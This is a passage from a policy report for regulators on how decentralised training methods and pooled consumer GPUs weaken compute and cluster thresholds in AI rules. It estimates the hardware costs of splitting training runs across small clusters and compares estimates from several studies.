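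The two forecasts concern the frontier, but a threshold's weakness depends on its level. A network that lags the frontier by a factor of 1,000 does not threaten a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it is already within a factor of about two of a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's argument about scarce hardware also does not apply to a wealthy company or a government that spreads its own chips over many sites.

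### Which link-speed clauses lose their force

The American clauses, at 100 and 300 gigabits per second, were meant for very large clusters, so the relevant question is how fast the links between large sites must be. Charles and colleagues simulated this for three models. The table shows the link speed, in gigabits per second, at which the replicas would spend 95% of their time computing if they didn't use SparseLoCo's compression.

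| Model | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, 100 steps | DiLoCo, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 222 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 324 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 687 | 72 | 28 |

With ordinary data parallelism, the two large models need links faster than both American limits. With DiLoCo at 100 steps, every required link speed falls below both, so a company could join several large sites into one run without meeting either definition. The order already excluded separate sites because it applied only to a single data centre. The Commerce Department's proposal had no such condition, but its speed limit meant it would not have covered sites that switched to DiLoCo.

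The draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second fails in the same way for small clusters, as the worked example showed. But its wording is broader than a simple speed limit, because Scher and colleagues define the figure as the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines. INTELLECT-1's 14 sites had links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, so their sum could have been from 7 to 56 gigabits per second. Read literally, the clause might have covered that network on some days and not on others. It would also cover any 250 AI servers with ordinary broadband, even unrelated ones, because the internet connects them all.

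Lowering the clause's speed threshold would not fix it. To cover the household line in the worked example, the threshold would have to be below 100 megabits per second. Rahman cites an average American broadband connection of 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, so nearly every computer with a fast connection would count as part of one cluster. He also rejects capping bandwidth as an extreme burden on the public. Slower links still require more hardware. In his simulator, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 16 clusters of about 16 H100-equivalents each at 1 gigabit per second, 34 at 100 megabits and 168 at 30 megabits.

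The treaty's clause on chips "networked to perform workloads together" applies at any link speed, so it would cover both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. The clause is still weak on evidence, and who has to provide that evidence depends on whether the training is distributed or decentralised. In distributed training, a company spreads a run over its own sites, so it knows the total and can report it. In decentralised training, each owner sees only one site, and the clause does not say whether the organiser, every contributor, or both must report.

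Training-run thresholds have a similar gap. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, and making up for its loss of quality increases that number. But if each participant counted only its own share, the average contributor to Covenant-72B would have performed at most 6.9 × 10^21 operations. That is below the treaty's monitoring threshold, even though the whole run was 48 times the threshold. A rule that counts all the operations used to train a model, whoever performs them, closes this gap.

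Link speed still identifies the machines that make up one replica, because DiLoCo doesn't reduce the traffic inside a replica. A single replica can span slow connections only if developers split the model's layers among machines in a special way and compress the data that passes between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) relies on the importance of fast links when it proposes limits, built into the chips, on how many of them can connect to form a cluster. Such limits would keep replicas, and therefore the models in them, small. Separate replicas could still share a training run unless the limits also blocked occasional transfers of a few gigabytes over an ordinary network.

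## Step five: test the threshold against pooled consumer GPUs

Each contributor to Covenant-72B had to hold a complete copy of the model, which took at least eight B200s. Pipeline parallelism over the internet removes that requirement by dividing the model's layers among many machines. A contributor then needs memory for only a few layers, so one gaming card can be enough, and almost all thresholds exclude such cards.

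Consumer cards can undermine a threshold in two ways. In a stockpile, one owner buys thousands of cards and installs them in a building as a cluster of cheaper chips. A threshold that counts every chip by its speed covers this cluster on paper. In a pool, thousands of owners each connect a card or two over the internet. A pool has no site to register or inspect, and only a clause about joint workloads, like the draft treaty's, covers it.

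### Why gaming cards fall outside the count

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the American rules in 2024. Exporters needed a licence to sell the fastest gaming cards to China, but the cards qualified for a special exception because their makers did not design or market them for data centres. A card's treatment therefore depended on its marketing as well as its speed. IAPS still advised keeping the distinction between gaming and data-centre cards for the time being, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not work around.

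Privacy is the other reason. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match the computing power of about 33 H100s, so a threshold at that level would start to intrude on consumer hardware. By the same ratio, the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about 48 gaming GPUs. No household owns that many, but a large gaming café might.

### How a gaming card compares with an H100

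NVIDIA's RTX 4090, released in 2022, is the usual example of a high-end gaming card. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications for both chips. The H100's speed and link also appear in *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a research machine built on H100s. The link speeds are totals for both directions, and the prices are based on Rahman's $25,000 for an H100 and the ratio that IAPS gives.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 | Card as a share of an H100 |
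|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 330 trillion | 989 trillion | 33% |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB | 30% |
| Speed of that memory | 1,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 30% |
| Link to other chips | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7% |
| Price | Under $2,500 | $25,000 | Under 10% |

The card has about a third of the H100's speed and memory for less than a tenth of the price. IAPS puts the advantage at three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. The H100 is far ahead only in the links between chips, which matter when many chips work on one model.

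Consumer GPUs lose some of their price advantage in practice. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards also fit badly into servers, and NVIDIA's driver licence forbids using them in data centres. IAPS considers these problems manageable with a lot of engineering, and cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards with more memory or a different shape.

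The distinction between consumer and professional hardware is less clear in newer products. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) points out that Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, supports 128 gigabytes, which its graphics cores share with the rest of the computer. Eleven such laptops exceed the draft treaty's 1,280 gigabytes if shared memory counts as accelerator memory, so a definition has to specify whether it does.

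In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Pluralis Research, a company that builds software for pooled training, uses Macs on ordinary internet connections to generate the model's answers during reinforcement learning, while a data-centre GPU updates the model. Generating the answers often takes more than 90% of the run's time, so most of the machine time in this kind of training can move to computers that no threshold counts.

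### Training a model that no single card can hold

Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages, each with a few consecutive layers:

1. A machine that holds the first stage runs a batch of text through its layers. It sends the resulting activations to a machine that holds the next stage.
2. The batch passes through the remaining stages in order, and the last machine measures the prediction error.
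3. The error signal travels back through the stages, and each machine uses it to compute the gradient for its own layers.
4. Each machine updates its own layers. Machines that hold the same stage occasionally average their parameters so that they don't drift apart.

The drawback is that pipeline stages exchange data for every batch, while DiLoCo's replicas can train for 30 or 100 steps without sending anything. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each transfer carries 4,096 numbers per token, or 67 megabytes at 32 bits per number, which takes more than five seconds at 100 megabits per second. If each of the 32 layers sits on a different machine, one pass through the model takes about three minutes.

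Pluralis reduces the traffic by changing the model's design. In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for each token. Pluralis makes every layer build its result from the same small set of patterns. In a later model, the list has 5,120 numbers but there are only about 51 patterns. A machine sends only the amount of each pattern, and the next machine, which stores the patterns, rebuilds the full list exactly. Traffic falls about 100-fold, so the five-second transfer takes about 0.05 seconds.

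Larger models need less bandwidth per operation. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) calls this the square-cube law. In the paper's simplified model, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends on a result of n² numbers. In a language model, doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the traffic and quadruples the arithmetic, which halves the bandwidth needed per operation. A drafter therefore can't rely on slow household connections to limit the size of a pooled model.

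Ryabinin and colleagues also dealt with machines dropping out. Several machines hold each stage of the model, and small programs called trainers route each batch through the stages, sending more work to faster machines. If a machine fails, the trainer sends the batch to another with the same layers. The team trained a model with one billion parameters shared across layers (about 13 billion without sharing) on low-power T4 GPUs with links below 200 megabits per second.

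### What pooled cards have trained

Pluralis has since carried out three public training runs. The table combines token counts from Snewin, Pluralis' *What is Agora?* and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the report on the largest run. The operation counts for the first and last runs are estimates from the six-operations rule.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
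| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Only Pluralis-8B passed the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty starts monitoring, and Covenant-72B, which used data-centre chips, was about 16 times larger.

The number of participants or GPUs can overstate a pool's computing power. Node0 had 303 participants with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs and ran for just over three weeks. About a dozen RTX 4090s, running at the utilisation Pluralis-8B later reached, could have done the same arithmetic in that time. Many of Node0's machines were slow or stayed only briefly, and Snewin reports that some managed to average their updates with only a tenth of their peers.

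Pluralis-8B was much more efficient. It ran for 40 days with 330 contributing machines, but never more than 63 at once. Together with Pluralis's own machines, they had a rated speed equal to about 40 H100s, of which the run used 24%. Per unit of rated speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster training a similar model. Under the assumptions in step one, a single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do the same number of operations in about three weeks. So far, then, pooled cards have done only what the treaty's 16-chip line already allows.

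Avraham and colleagues report that the model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. The reference run used the same compressed design and the same sparse averaging, in which machines average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, but it stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the public run. The comparison shows that slow and unreliable machines did little harm, but it doesn't measure how much the compression itself reduces quality.

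The hardware was also less typical of home computers than the term "consumer GPUs" suggests. Gaming cards were in 55% of the contributing machines, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. Half of the machines had more than 504 gigabytes of main memory and download speeds above 703 megabits per second, which is unusual for a home computer. Pluralis says that its runs combine home GPUs with machines from cloud providers and GPU rental marketplaces. An overseer could therefore reach some of a pool's hardware through the companies that rent it out.

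### Unreliable and dishonest contributors

Contributors come and go constantly. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures while Pluralis-8B was being trained. A newcomer downloads a saved copy of its stage, then follows the others for 500 steps before its parameters count in the average. When many contributors left together around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

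Dishonest contributors are a harder problem. Someone paid for computing could send made-up gradients, which take no work to produce, and a saboteur could send harmful ones. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, says that no method with low overhead can yet prove that a contributor did the work. Recomputing a gradient isn't conclusive, because rounding makes even correct results differ slightly between machines. Long suggests that contributors put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds an error outside some tolerance. For now, Pluralis checks that each machine runs unmodified software, and Snewin describes the version of this check used in Node0 as weak.

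Pooled training and federated learning both spread work over many devices, but federated learning aims to keep data where it is. A phone keyboard might learn from its users' typing, for example, with each phone sending back an updated model without the text. Federated learning normally uses a central server and a model small enough for each device. In pooled training, the text is usually public and participants share hardware. A clause on "training across many devices" would cover both, so a drafter worried about large models should attach the duty to the total number of operations.

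### How much computing power a pool could gather

The next table shows how many cards as fast as an RTX 4090 a pool would need to perform a given number of operations if the cards ran constantly at Pluralis-8B's 24% utilisation. The two durations are the longest sensible runs from step one, under current conditions and under the draft treaty.

| Operations | Cards for 4.5 months | Cards for 740 days |
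|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (treaty limit on further training) | 110 | 20 |
| 10^24 (treaty prohibition) | 1,100 | 200 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | 110,000 | 20,000 |

These figures are this report's own minimum estimates. A pool loses some training quality when many machines work on separate copies of the same layers, so its model would be weaker than the operation count suggests. Pluralis has also not shown that its software works with thousands of machines. It limited Pluralis-8B to about 60 contributors at a time and decided against adding machines to the slowest stage, because more copies would have drifted further apart.

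Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join that run and only 208 got in, so the supply of computers was not the constraint. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, drew far more. Its volunteers connected more than two million devices in March 2020, when the project was looking for drug targets in the virus that causes COVID-19.

Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as went into GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes the peak lasts for 100 days and every operation is useful. Long gives a peak of only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and calls it temporary. With Long's figure and the utilisation of Pluralis-8B, the total falls to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which is still above the treaty's prohibition threshold.

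Modern hardware pushes the estimate the other way. Most of Folding@home's devices in 2020 were ordinary processors, and about 7,400 RTX 4090s can match its peak speed when running 16-bit calculations. Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, already runs at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than a third of that peak.

Networks that pay contributors can attract far more hardware than those that rely on volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin's miners have built about $30 billion of infrastructure. The same sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations. Long compares electricity use and finds that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times the draw of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, so the mining hardware in these comparisons could not train a model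 today. The comparisons show how much people will build when a network pays them, but no training network has yet attracted payments on that scale.

Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the 20-fold yearly growth from step four for another three to six years. It still expects them to stay behind the frontier this decade, partly because large companies can build more efficient data centres and have little reason to join. Templar was about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres in December 2025. A fixed limit of 10^24 is much easier to reach than the frontier, since 1,100 gaming cards used efficiently could pass it in 4.5 months.

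### Stockpiling: the IAPS simulation

IAPS studied the other route, in which Chinese buyers collect as many high-end consumer GPUs as they can up to 2035. It simulated three scenarios:

- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chip-making succeed and the policy on consumer GPUs stays about the same.
- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because the United States would react, and treats it as an upper bound.
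- With improved enforcement, they have less access to the legal market and must also smuggle cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected for GPT-5. At the 24% utilisation used above, 100,000 RTX 4090s would take about a month to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations of a GPT-4-sized run.

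IAPS also found that the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that it expected China to get from its own AI chips. Buyers' motive for using gaming cards therefore depends mostly on how well Chinese chip-making does. If domestic chips are plentiful and have good software, few buyers would want gaming cards except as a stopgap.

The simulation dates from 2024, and some of its premises are out of date. The Commerce Department has since revised its chip rules, and by December 2025 Epoch AI described GPT-4 as belonging to the previous generation of frontier models. Pooling software has improved. IAPS assumed that buyers would install their cards in data centres, but Pluralis-8B has since shown that gaming cards in scattered locations can train a small model together. A buyer could therefore spread a stockpile over many sites, though training would be somewhat slower.

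Whether a cluster threshold covers the stockpile of consumer GPUs depends mainly on how the threshold is defined. In one building, 100,000 cards are equivalent to about 33,000 H100s, or 2,000 times the draft treaty's threshold. A threshold that exempts all products sold as consumer cards would miss them, but one that exempts only small numbers of cards would cover the building without covering households.

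### The case for exempting consumer cards

In *Part III* of a study of devices that would check or enforce rules on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that regulators can probably exempt consumer GPUs if makers limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and governments stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. For example, makers could pay a small tax on cards with fast networking, and inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.

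The argument about large buyers is strong. The larger the share of all gaming cards one buyer collects, the more conspicuous the purchases become, and intelligence agencies and inspectors would be looking for them. Restrictions would also come too late for the cards people already own. A government could not realistically recall them, so a malicious buyer could use old cards if new ones were restricted.

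A third argument depends on keeping model parameters private. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could run or fine-tune a model on a few cards, but expect them to lack access to the most powerful models, because the proposed devices would protect the parameters. That doesn't help with strong models whose parameters are already public. As step three showed, four gaming cards can fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model.

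The main disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Aarne and Petrie say that training very powerful models across home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", where "very powerful" is relative to the best models of the time. Pluralis-8B doesn't contradict this, since its training used thousands of times fewer operations than frontier models. They also argue that governance needs to control only the moving frontier, because whoever has the most computing power can use stronger models for defence. A regulator who accepts that argument can exempt gaming cards with little risk. But the draft treaty tries to keep everyone below a fixed level for years, and a pool of gaming cards could eventually reach it.

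Even then, gaming cards may not be the easiest way around the treaty. Rahman calculates that 101 unregistered clusters of data-centre chips could match the training of GPT-4. A government or wealthy company would probably prefer using such clusters to persuading thousands of strangers to pool their cards.

### Stopping a run that many people own

The strongest reason to worry about pools is that nobody may be able to switch one off, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread over a network keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its layers. If contributors earn money from the model, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to join. To stop the model, contributors would have to leave at about the same time.

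Long describes an emergency measure in which outsiders could join a dangerous run and deliberately send bad gradients until the training failed. This works only while the network can't reliably detect false work. Better checks against cheating would therefore make a run harder to stop, and if the checks were nearly perfect, physical action, such as cutting communications, might be the only option left.

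Despite this, Long argues that collective training lowers the overall risk. Anyone can see the data and the training recipe, so outsiders can look for dangerous behaviour that a company might hide. Contributors would share control, which would weaken the race between companies. If no one can extract the complete parameters, no one can remove the model's safeguards in private.

Public data and a public recipe help people notice a problem, but they don't replace an off switch, because someone must still be able to act on it. Long's account of false gradients also weakens the claim that openness rules out hidden tampering, since a contributor could send harmful updates to a run whose recipe is public. If nobody can extract the parameters, independent evaluators can't examine them either. Long works at Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

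So far the problem is theoretical, because Pluralis could have stopped all of its runs. In Pluralis-8B it operated the first and last stages itself, kept four machines in each middle stage, and saved copies of every stage. It therefore held all the layers of the model, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Pluralis also issued the short-lived credentials that contributors needed, so it could exclude anyone by refusing to renew them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised in this sense, but their goal is a system that needs no central coordinator. In Pluralis-13B, machines already passed activations directly to each other instead of through central trainers.

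As long as a pool has an organiser, a regulator can hold someone responsible. Pluralis recorded which machines took part, measured the total operations and controlled admission, so it could have reported the run and stopped it on request. A drafter can require the organiser to do both and place no duties on individual contributors. Epoch AI concludes more broadly that decentralised projects limit which models a rule can reach if enforcing it depends on large data centres. If software makes the organiser unnecessary, a duty to report or stop a run would have to fall on thousands of card owners, each of whom sees only a few layers of the model.

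## Step six: estimate the cost of passing a training limit with small clusters

Steps one to five tested one technique at a time. To judge a training limit, a drafter also needs to estimate how much hardware someone would have to buy to pass the limit with clusters that each stay below the cluster threshold. Rahman built a simulator that combines the separate losses into one estimate, and published the results in May 2026. The code is public and has a web version, so a regulator can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

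In Rahman's scenario, each cluster has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit, and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Training can last up to 740 days, the longest sensible run under the treaty. He covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, because it needs the most communication.

### How the simulator combines the losses

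The simulator starts from the operations that all the clusters perform and multiplies them by factors between 0 and 1:

effective operations = operations performed × η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

quality-adjusted operations = effective operations × χ

Effective operations are the number that one well-connected cluster would need to train an equally good model of the same size. The factors are:

- η_H, the loss from synchronising rarely. Rahman models it as 1 − α log₁₀ H, where H is the number of steps between updates and α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps leaves about 0.91.
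- η_comp, the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep, the loss from averaging replicas that trained on different text. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- η_act, the loss from compressing activations. It applies only when several clusters share one copy of the model, like the pipelines in step five.
- χ, the discount for overtraining from step one. It applies because the memory of a small cluster limits the size of the model.

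In a run of 10^25 effective operations, the replica factor causes most of the loss before overtraining. Rahman's totals imply that the chips reach about 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, compared with the 50% assumed in step one, so one cluster performs 8.1 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. With no losses, the run would need 12.3 clusters. Rahman puts the combined factor at 0.37, which raises the number to 34 (12.3 / 0.37, rounded up). Compression accounts for a factor of 0.99 and rare synchronisation for 0.90 to 0.98, which leaves about 0.4 for the replicas.

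The calculation is circular, because adding clusters usually adds replicas, which lowers the factor. A regulator working by hand can guess the number of clusters, find the factor for that number, recalculate the number, and repeat until it stops changing.

The table gives Rahman's totals. The operations performed come from dividing the effective operations by the combined factor.

| Target in effective operations | Clusters | Hardware cost | Combined factor | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted operations |
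|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

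These costs cover only hardware. Rahman doubles the price of the chips to allow for servers and networking, which brings a cluster of 16 H100s to about $807,000. Electricity adds little. Parshall estimates that such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, so running it for 740 days would use about 460,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $46,000 at ten cents each.

A drafter has to decide which of the three operation counts matters. The EU's threshold counts operations performed, so 13 clusters costing about $10 million would reach 10^25. Their model would be worse than one trained with 10^25 operations in a single data centre. Matching the data-centre run at the same model size would take 34 clusters costing $31 million. Matching the best model that 10^25 operations can train, which would be larger, would take 101 to 625 clusters costing $91 million to $441 million.

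The difference is greatest at 10^26 operations, where $3.8 billion of hardware would produce a model only about as good as one from a balanced run of 2.1 × 10^25. A network of small clusters can therefore exceed a legal limit long before it matches the models the limit was written for.

Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^25 run over small clusters costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. The same arithmetic gives a ratio of 1.6 at 10^24 and 38 at 10^26. By these figures, using small clusters to get past a training limit is cheap when the limit is low but becomes very expensive as the limit rises.

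### How far the estimate goes beyond the evidence

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters (step four). The 10^26 estimate uses thousands of clusters, so it depends heavily on how the penalty grows. This matters little for the 10^24 estimate, which uses only two replicas, although its model is nearly six times larger than any in those experiments. Splitting a model among clusters adds uncertainty. With eight stages and conservative values for the loss at each, η_act falls to 0.56, and a network of 2,000 clusters would have 49% fewer quality-adjusted operations than in Rahman's best guess.

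Covenant-72B is the largest real run Rahman has used to check the simulator. It compressed updates far more than the 16-fold he had assumed, and he raised the setting to 150-fold. He also counts the model's good test scores as support for the simulator, but they are weak evidence of how much the method reduces quality, for the reasons given in step four.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) have since tested more replicas, up to 128, on small models of up to a billion parameters in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* Quality fell as they added replicas, but a better averaging rule recovered part of the loss. The rule separates the averaged update into independent directions and gives each the same strength, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Its advantage over standard DiLoCo grew with the number of replicas.

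*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause of the penalty. When the total batch stays the same, adding replicas gives each one less text, so its gradient is noisier. Each replica's optimiser rescales that gradient before the replicas average their results, which gives a different answer from averaging first and rescaling afterwards. The difference appears at the first step, before the replicas drift apart. The effect is smaller with some optimisers, and the best ones degraded up to 6% less at 96 replicas than earlier methods.

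Both teams worked far below the scale of the draft treaty's limits, and no method removed the penalty. But their results show that the factor that causes most of the loss in Rahman's estimate depends partly on the choice of software. A cost estimate based on today's methods will therefore probably be too high within a few years.

Other assumptions favour the evader. Rahman assumes that a run of 10^26 operations can use tens of trillions of tokens without repeating any, which is more text than developers have gathered from the open web, and that all clusters finish each round together. Some of his choices work against the evader. His extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and he considers the overtraining discount too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often overtrain on purpose. The discount also relies on a scaling rule fitted to runs of at most 6 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman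 says the error could be in either direction.

The assumed duration matters most to how a regulator should read the prices. The 740 days apply only under the draft treaty, and the EU and California regulate without such a treaty. At the current limit of 4.5 months from step one, each cluster performs less than a fifth of the operations. Passing the EU's threshold then costs at least $165 million instead of $31 million, and more once the quality lost to the extra replicas is counted. Rahman writes that small clusters would still pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months. That is true of his larger networks and the treaty's limit of 10^24, but the 34 clusters in the table would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 effective operations in that time, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

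### Why one version gives 298 clusters and the other 4,706

Parshall's study of power-grid monitoring, published in November 2026, uses a modified copy of the same simulator. In this version, performing 10^26 operations in two years takes 298 clusters at the draft treaty's limits, compared with 4,706 in the original. At $807,000 per cluster, the hardware would cost about $240 million instead of $3.8 billion.

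Parshall's estimate differs from Rahman's in three ways. It gives each cluster a link of 1 gigabit per second, ten times faster than Rahman's. It includes a "search fix" that corrects how the program looks for the best arrangement. It also applies the replica penalty only to the reducible part of the loss, which excludes the error that would remain however long training lasted, since no model can predict text perfectly. A given percentage of the reducible part is smaller than the same percentage of the whole loss, so this change should soften the penalty. But Charles and colleagues, whose experiments Rahman used for the replica factor, reported their penalties as percentages of the whole loss, so a regulator should check the conversion in the code before relying on the softer version.

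Parshall doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, but the published totals give some clues. Running at full speed for 740 days, 4,706 clusters would perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations. In Rahman's totals they perform only 2.5 × 10^26, about 7% of that, presumably because the chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data. At this scale the original simulator splits each copy of the model among clusters, which must exchange activations over a slow connection for every batch. Parshall's 298 clusters could perform at most 2.4 × 10^26 operations in the same time. Both versions of the run therefore involve about the same amount of arithmetic and differ mainly in how much of the time the chips are working.

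Faster links could account for most of this gap. If waiting time shrank in proportion to link speed, the 4,706 clusters would fall to about 470. The search fix may also matter. In Rahman's smaller runs, the combined factor declines from 0.60 with 7 clusters to 0.26 with 101. If that trend continued, roughly 1,000 clusters would be enough for 10^26 even on slow links, so the original search may have missed cheaper arrangements. Running the original code at 1 gigabit per second would show how much of the gap comes from the links.

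The two versions nearly agree at lower limits. For 10^25 operations with links of 1 gigabit per second, Rahman gets 16 clusters and Parshall gets 15. For 10^26, Epoch AI's simpler rule from step four, a 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in replicas, gives about 400 clusters without accounting for waiting or memory. That is much closer to Parshall's figure than to Rahman's.

Parshall acknowledges that nobody knows the true overhead at frontier scale. I would still plan for a few hundred clusters and a few hundred million dollars at 10^26, and treat $3.8 billion as the high end. A regulator can't safely assume slow links, because Rahman himself writes that the cost of a faster internet connection is negligible next to hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without the memory limit in the draft treaty, Parshall's figure drops from 298 to 131.

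### Who would pay these prices

Whether small clusters undermine a threshold depends on who wants to pass it and what the rule would otherwise require of them. California's SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Even on Parshall's figures, splitting a 10^26 run among small clusters costs about $140 million more than running it in one place. No company would spend that much to avoid paperwork. Rahman calls the present costs "economically unpalatable" for this reason, but expects some developers to pay them if regulation starts to block what they want to build. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive".

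The large companies are also easy to monitor. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about distributed training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train frontier models, even across several sites, so a government can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a training run between providers.

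I find this convincing for frontier training, whose growing scale keeps the list of companies short. The article's claim that anyone linking small sites would need large fibre-optic cables, whose construction would be easy to spot, has held up poorly. The largest model it could cite from a DiLoCo run had 10 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion over the internet. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to spread out, and the runs in steps four and five have confirmed that.

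The policy writer Dean Ball had argued the opposite in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. His main example was a proposal to make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. He wrote that anyone could see from such a rule exactly how to avoid it, by dividing the run into pieces below the threshold, perhaps as few as three or four. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with breaking up bank payments to avoid reporting rules, and consider it much more feasible with low-communication training.

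Ball was unsure in 2024 whether a run could span many sites or mix different kinds of chips. Later experiments have done both, at least with models far smaller than those at the frontier. His argument is strongest against rules that count each customer or site separately. A rule that counts the whole run still formally applies, but the regulator has to find every part of the run.

Ball had two other objections that don't depend on distributed training. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, while better methods let small models catch up with the large ones it was meant for. OpenAI's o1 models, released that autumn, also gained ability by using more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. But Ball considered training on millions of home computers unlikely, and he wasn't very worried that the leading companies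 would hide their runs. He accepted thresholds as a reasonable short-term way to cover the models of the four largest companies, but opposed them as a lasting rule for everyone else.

The "enforcement gap" that Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window* is widest under a low, permanent limit. He argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. On Rahman's figures, the first condition already fails at 10^24 operations, since two clusters with 32 chips in total are enough. A start-up, a university or a criminal group could afford the $1.6 million, so a list of a dozen companies would not cover everyone able to do it.

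In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman argues that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections together make it highly unlikely that a network of small clusters could stay secret. This is partly because the network would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting every one, and somebody would talk. That reasoning applies to a frontier-scale run on slow links, but a handful of people could maintain two clusters at the treaty's limit, so in that case the regulator has to rely mostly on knowing where the chips are.

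Governments are harder to deter than private firms at every scale. A state that wants a frontier model can afford either $240 million or $3.8 billion, and it can control what its own companies, cloud providers and employees disclose. Heim and Pilz assume a government that watches private firms. Between rival states, the cost of using small clusters is a weak deterrent, and a treaty needs checks that don't depend on the other side's records.

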